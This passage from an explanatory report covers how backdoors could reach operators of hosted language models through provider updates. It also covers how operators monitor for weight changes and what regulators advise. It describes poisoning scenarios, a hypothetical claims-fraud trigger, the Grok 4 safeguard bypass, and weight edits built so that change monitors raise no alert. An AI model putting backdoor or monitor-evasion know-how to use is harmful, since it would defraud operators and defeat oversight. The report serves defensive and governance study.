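| Poisons public text or the provider's own training data | The weights of a later version | Gets the backdoor when the provider moves the alias | Gets it on choosing the new version |
| Replaces the weights on the provider's servers | The weights behind an existing name | Gets it at once | Gets it at once |
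| Edits the system prompt or serving software | Another layer behind an existing name | Gets it at once | Gets it at once if the snapshot doesn't fix that layer |

In the first case, suppose someone has poisoned the provider's training data so that the next version recommends payment whenever a claim contains a certain phrase. The new version passes the provider's tests, and the provider moves the alias to it. The next day, a fraudster submits a claim with the phrase, and the insurer pays. The insurer's log shows the approved model name, prompt and settings.

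With a snapshot, the insurer would keep the old version until it chose to upgrade or the provider retired that version. The upgrade would go through change control, but the old claims used for testing would almost certainly not contain the phrase. The snapshot therefore delays the backdoor and creates a record of when it arrived, but doesn't make the insurer much more likely to find it. The delay could still help if someone else discovered the backdoor in the meantime.

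In the second case, the provider is breaking its promise without knowing it. An intruder can replace a snapshot's weights without changing its name. The provider, but not the insurer, can catch this by regularly comparing the hash of the weights on its servers with a signed record, as Banerjee recommends.

Banerjee considers direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they leave clear traces. Banerjee's examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, do sharply raise a model's loss, but the edits that Zeng and colleagues made barely changed predictions on clean inputs. A provider that watched only the loss would probably miss such an edit, although it could easily find it by comparing the file with a saved checkpoint. Banerjee suspects that companies in a hurry may skip such checks.

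One successful attack on a provider could reach every operator that uses the model. Banerjee is more concerned about an obscure trigger phrase that attackers plant only in systems they have already broken into, because a common trigger risks discovery.

### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a deliberate backdoor reaching operators through an update to a hosted model. MITRE's July data list poisoned models only as "Demonstrated", which is consistent with this. The malicious templates that Düzgün found were in downloadable models.

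The closest known case was apparently an accident. Banerjee reports that xAI's Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when a prompt contained the nickname of a researcher known for publishing jailbreaks. Banerjee attributes this to training on posts from X that contained many of the researcher's jailbreak prompts. If so, a model already in use learned what was in effect a backdoor from public data, though Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone planned it. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing Grok 4 with a model trained without those posts.

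The absence of public cases is only weak reassurance. A backdoor is built to stay hidden, outsiders can't inspect the weights, and a provider that found one might prefer not to publicise it. Still, none of the documented changes in behaviour points to sabotage. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial APIs with very short, repeated requests and found multiple undisclosed changes. Bug fixes, new hardware and changes of number format could all produce such results. When a model name always refers to the same weights, Anthropic says an unexpected difference in behaviour is most likely caused by an infrastructure update.

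Ordinary drift and a backdoor also look different to an operator. Drift usually shows up on the inputs that operators send every day, as the flattery in GPT-4o did, while a well-made backdoor leaves those answers nearly unchanged. Drift shows that something in the provider's system changed, which is a reason to retest but hardly evidence of an attack. If operators notice no drift, they still know very little about whether the model has a backdoor.

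### The case for letting providers update

Providers have good reasons not to wait for each customer's approval. If a provider kept the old version of a model available while customers reviewed the fix for a new jailbreak, attackers could keep using the vulnerable version. Waiting also prolongs ordinary faults. Few operators would have wanted to keep the image bug in GPT-6 Sol or the flattering version of GPT-4o until they had finished a review.

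Providers can also test on a scale that operators can't. OpenAI draws many of its evaluations from real traffic. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes imitating a new model's deployment as realistically as possible before release. A trigger that occurs in one request in a million would probably appear in 3 million replayed requests but not in the insurer's 20,000 old claims.

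That advantage is real for triggers that occur naturally, provided that someone recognises the payload when it appears. It disappears if the attacker invents a phrase that nobody has ever sent, and it helps little against an insider who can influence the tests or knows how they work. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that traditional evaluations can miss new kinds of misbehaviour, which then surprise the developer after release. A provider that tests for general safety also won't necessarily check whether a model still reads the insurer's claims correctly. In July 2023, before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI employees had written that updates might worsen performance on some tasks while most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

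The argument for speed is strongest for filters and urgent fixes. It is much weaker for a new model generation, because the provider can usually release it under a new name and keep the old one available for some months, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for many of their models.

Better testing by providers also depends on having a finished version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from what it encounters while it serves users. Training and deployment would then be a single process, with no separate release for the provider or the insurer to review, and the weights could change within hours of the model passing its tests.

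## Detecting and governing provider-managed updates

An operator can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, but it can look for changes by sending the same short request every hour and comparing the responses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities from which the model chooses its first token. Comparing the text of the answers works poorly, because models choose tokens partly at random and a small change to the weights may leave the most likely answer the same.

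### Log Probability Tracking

Some providers return the logarithms of the highest token probabilities along with the answer. A token with a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values. These numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process each request together with other customers' requests and may use different processors each time. The monitor therefore compares averages:

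1. Send the prompt "x", ask for a single token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this the same number of times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.

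The result is the test statistic

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 in the first period and −0.56, −1.31 and −2.13 in the second. The differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.06.

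To test whether 0.06 is more than noise, the monitor pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates $S$. It repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence that something changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise. The method reliably detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single example. It also detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights.

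The table compares the method with two others that use only the text of the answers. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
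| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two methods overlap, so the new method may not be more accurate overall than the algebra test. Its big advantage is its lower cost. An earlier project ran benchmarks on five hosted models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each consisting of one model at one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed any.

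The rule for these live services was much stricter than the laboratory test. An operator that tested every hour and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time would get about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitor would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning. They also could not confirm that every suspected change was real. When they asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

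Many operators can't use this method, because only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers have a reason to withhold them, since other researchers have used them to extract hidden details of a model's structure. A provider can also make monitoring more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

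### Services that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second method, B3IT, for services that return no log probabilities. B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. If two tokens lead all the others and their internal scores differ by $g$, the probability of the first one at temperature $T$ is

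$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens are tied and an update raises the first one's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an operator would need more than 100,000 samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough. If the first token had already been ahead by 1, the model would choose it practically every time at the lower temperature before and after the update, so the operator would see no difference.

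The operator finds such prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Computers round the scores, and small variations between runs can tip a near tie either way, so answers can differ even though exact ties should almost never occur in theory.

The operator then records 50 answers to each of five border prompts as a reference. Each later check sends all five prompts three times and measures how far the answers have moved from the reference. One prompt would not be enough, because when two answers are equally likely, three samples all match a quarter of the time even if the model has not changed. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, about 0.1%.

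B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

In a 23-day test on 53 live endpoints, the researchers found lasting changes at eight. One was Together AI's announced replacement of a Mistral model, which gives some independent support for the method. They later searched 131 endpoints for border inputs and found at least one at 78% of them. That search excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models. The method failed with two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's service, which hides the reasoning these models write before their answers.

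*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Monitor, another tool that needs only the text of the answers. It combines evidence from repeated checks and produces alerts and an audit trail for engineers and compliance staff. The insurer could use an alert to start a change request even if the provider announced nothing.

### What an alert reveals about a backdoor

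A monitor can react to a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because fine-tuning on poisoned data usually changes most of a model's weights, including those that determine its answer to the prompt "x". Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes that Log Probability Tracking is meant to detect, but they did not test one in either of their studies.

How the attacker trains the model affects the odds of detection. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method in the first study because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But those tests used a very low learning rate, and an attacker who wants a strong backdoor would probably change the weights more.

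An attacker who edits the weights directly may be able to avoid detection altogether. For a small change to the weights in direction $h$, Chauvin and colleagues show that the best possible test depends on one number, a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = (Jh)^\top F^{-1}(Jh)$$

$J$ describes how the token probabilities for the monitor's prompt change with each weight, and $F$ describes the random variation in the sampled answers. If the edit doesn't affect those probabilities, $Jh$ is zero and so is the ratio. Even the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags the edit only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

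Chauvin and colleagues point out that a random change to the weights would almost never have this property for a border input. But attackers don't choose their changes at random. Yin and colleagues designed their null-space edit to leave clean outputs unchanged, and a ShadowLogic branch also leaves them unchanged. The null-space edit might still be detectable, because a one-letter prompt may be quite unlike the attacker's sample of clean inputs. An attacker who knew the monitor's prompts could add them to that sample, so the operator should keep the prompts secret and change them from time to time.

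| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The provider fine-tunes the model on poisoned data and keeps its name | An alert, as after any other fine-tuning |
| An intruder makes an edit that doesn't affect the monitor's prompts | No alert |
| The provider fixes a bug or installs new processors | Possibly an alert, although there is no backdoor |
| The model already had a backdoor when monitoring began | No alert |

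In the last case, the monitor compares the backdoored model with itself, so even a perfect change detector would miss a backdoor already in the first version the operator approved.

The insurer can't tell from an alert whether a change is malicious, and most alerts will probably have an innocent cause. It should still ask the provider what changed and rerun its tests. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the model, the date of the alert may help the insurer decide which claims to recheck.

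### Guidance and contracts

A monitor detects an update only after it has happened. To learn about one in advance, the operator needs the provider's cooperation.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers some of what an operator should ask for. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's ASD and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and water-treatment plants.

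| Subject | What the agencies advise operators to do |
|---|---|
| Vendor disclosure | Negotiate contracts that describe a product's AI features in detail; expect vendors to report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
| Model supply chain | Require a software bill of materials and find out where the vendor hosts its models |
| Operator control | Agree on when the operator can switch AI features on or off; ask whether the product works without constant access to the vendor's cloud |
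| Safe operating bounds | Set limits that help detect drift, security risks and model changes that affect safety or performance; keep a record of a known good state |
| Fallback | Return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below set thresholds |

The recommended vendor disclosures don't include notice of model updates, so a vendor could provide everything on the list and still replace the model without telling the operator. The agencies also describe all action under the document as voluntary. The question about cloud access may be the most useful for change control, because a product that runs on the operator's premises without a connection can't receive an update until the operator allows it.

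The European standards body ETSI addresses updates more directly. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) succeeds a specification that CISA and its partners list as a leading technical standard. In ETSI's terms, the insurer's provider is a developer and the insurer is a system operator. The wording matters because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

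| Who | What ETSI expects | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Notify operators of security updates | Shall |
| Developer | Treat a major update as a new version and repeat security tests | Should |
| Developer | Help operators assess model changes, for example with preview access and versioned APIs | Should |
| Operator | Tell its own users before it updates a model | Shall |

The insurer's duty to warn its staff about a model update is therefore firmer than the provider's duty to give the insurer time to test it. If the provider updates the model without warning, the insurer can't tell its staff in advance. ETSI also says developers should log changes to system prompts and other settings, but lets them decide whether to share the log with operators.

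The insurer can try to fill these gaps through its contract. It could ask for a fixed version, notice before any change to the weights, system prompt or number format, a preview of each new version, and continued access to the old version for several months. Smaller customers may not have enough bargaining power to get all this. A notice clause wouldn't help if an intruder replaced the weights without the provider's knowledge.

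### Pre-approved change plans for medical devices

Medical devices provide a useful comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before companies may sell them. A manufacturer that wants to keep improving a device's AI can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

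Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on new images if the new version finds at least as many fractures in a fixed test set as the old one. The FDA would have reviewed the test before seeing any later version.

This arrangement suits a company that trains its own model. When a device uses a hosted language model, the provider decides when to update the model and may not know that a medical device depends on it. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling changes range from recording them in the manufacturer's internal quality system to requiring FDA authorisation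 before they take effect. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models.

The paper proposes no new rule, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. US device regulation has a working procedure for updates that manufacturers plan, but the FDA is still asking how to handle updates that model providers make.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of model developers voluntarily filing confidential documents with the agency, which device makers could refer to in their applications. These filings could give the FDA more information about provider-managed updates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says they might include "update notification commitments". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advises them to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes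 without waiting for the FDA. In 2024, it asked the agency whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unexpected change by a cloud provider.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, which would lower its clients' initial costs. The trade makes sense for ordinary faults, which tend to show up in use, but much less sense for backdoors, which rerunning the original benchmarks would probably miss.

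### When it is worth waiting

An operator with a fixed version can choose when to update. Waiting has a cost if the new version fixes a problem in the old one. Let $a$ be the daily cost of keeping the old version and $d$ the number of days that a review takes. Let $p$ be the chance that the new version has a serious fault, $q$ the chance that the review finds it, and $L$ the loss it would otherwise cause. Waiting for the review is worthwhile if

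$$p\,q\,L > a\,d$$

Suppose errors in the insurer's old version cost $2,000 a day and a review takes five days, so waiting costs $10,000. The insurer thinks there is a 2% chance that the new version misreads some type of claim, which would cost $1 million, and that its tests would catch the problem 80% of the time. The review then saves $0.02 \times 0.8 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$16{,}000$ on average, so the insurer should wait.

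The result is very different for a backdoor. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the update contains one that would cost $10 million, and its trigger occurs in one claim in a million. The chance $q$ that the insurer's 20,000 old claims include the trigger is about 2%, so the review saves only $0.001 \times 0.02 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$200$ on average. These figures are invented, but $q$ will be tiny for any well-hidden trigger. Fear of backdoors is a weak reason to delay an urgent fix if the operator will use the delay to run ordinary tests.

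The operator can make better use of the delay by running both versions on live inputs. The FDA's paper includes a similar method, "shadow deployment", in which a device works on real cases but its output doesn't affect patients. The insurer could send each new claim to both models, act only on the old one's recommendation, and have a person review any disagreement. If only the new version has a backdoor, the first claim with the trigger will probably produce a disagreement before the new model can cause a wrong payment.

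This roughly doubles the insurer's model costs and works only while the old version is available. It also fails if both versions have the backdoor, or if the fraudster waits until the trial is over.

### Limits on the model and a way to work without it

The operator may never find the trigger, so it also needs to reduce the loss $L$. It can do this by setting limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

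The insurer could let the model approve claims of up to $1,000 each, up to a total of $20,000 a day, and send everything else to a claims handler. A fraudster who knows the trigger could then steal at most $20,000 a day through automatic approvals. Random audits would limit how long the fraud could continue. If a person checks 2% of the automatic approvals, the chance of picking at least one of 50 fraudulent claims is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The auditor also has to recognise the claim as fraudulent, and will do better without first seeing the model's recommendation.

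Limits matter even more when a model can act on physical equipment. CISA and its partners advise operators to restrict active control by AI unless a person is involved, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A fixed upper limit on a pump's pressure works whether a high setting comes from a backdoor, a bug or a mistake. It can't stop harmful commands within the permitted range, so the operator has to consider what an attacker could do without exceeding any limit.

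A fallback triggered by a drop in average accuracy will not start when a backdoor activates, because the average hardly changes. Someone must also have the authority to turn the model off after an outside warning, such as a report that researchers have found a trigger. Going back to the provider's previous version may not help, since it could have the same backdoor. Conventional software or trained staff are safer substitutes, but CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, so the insurer should practise handling claims without the model.
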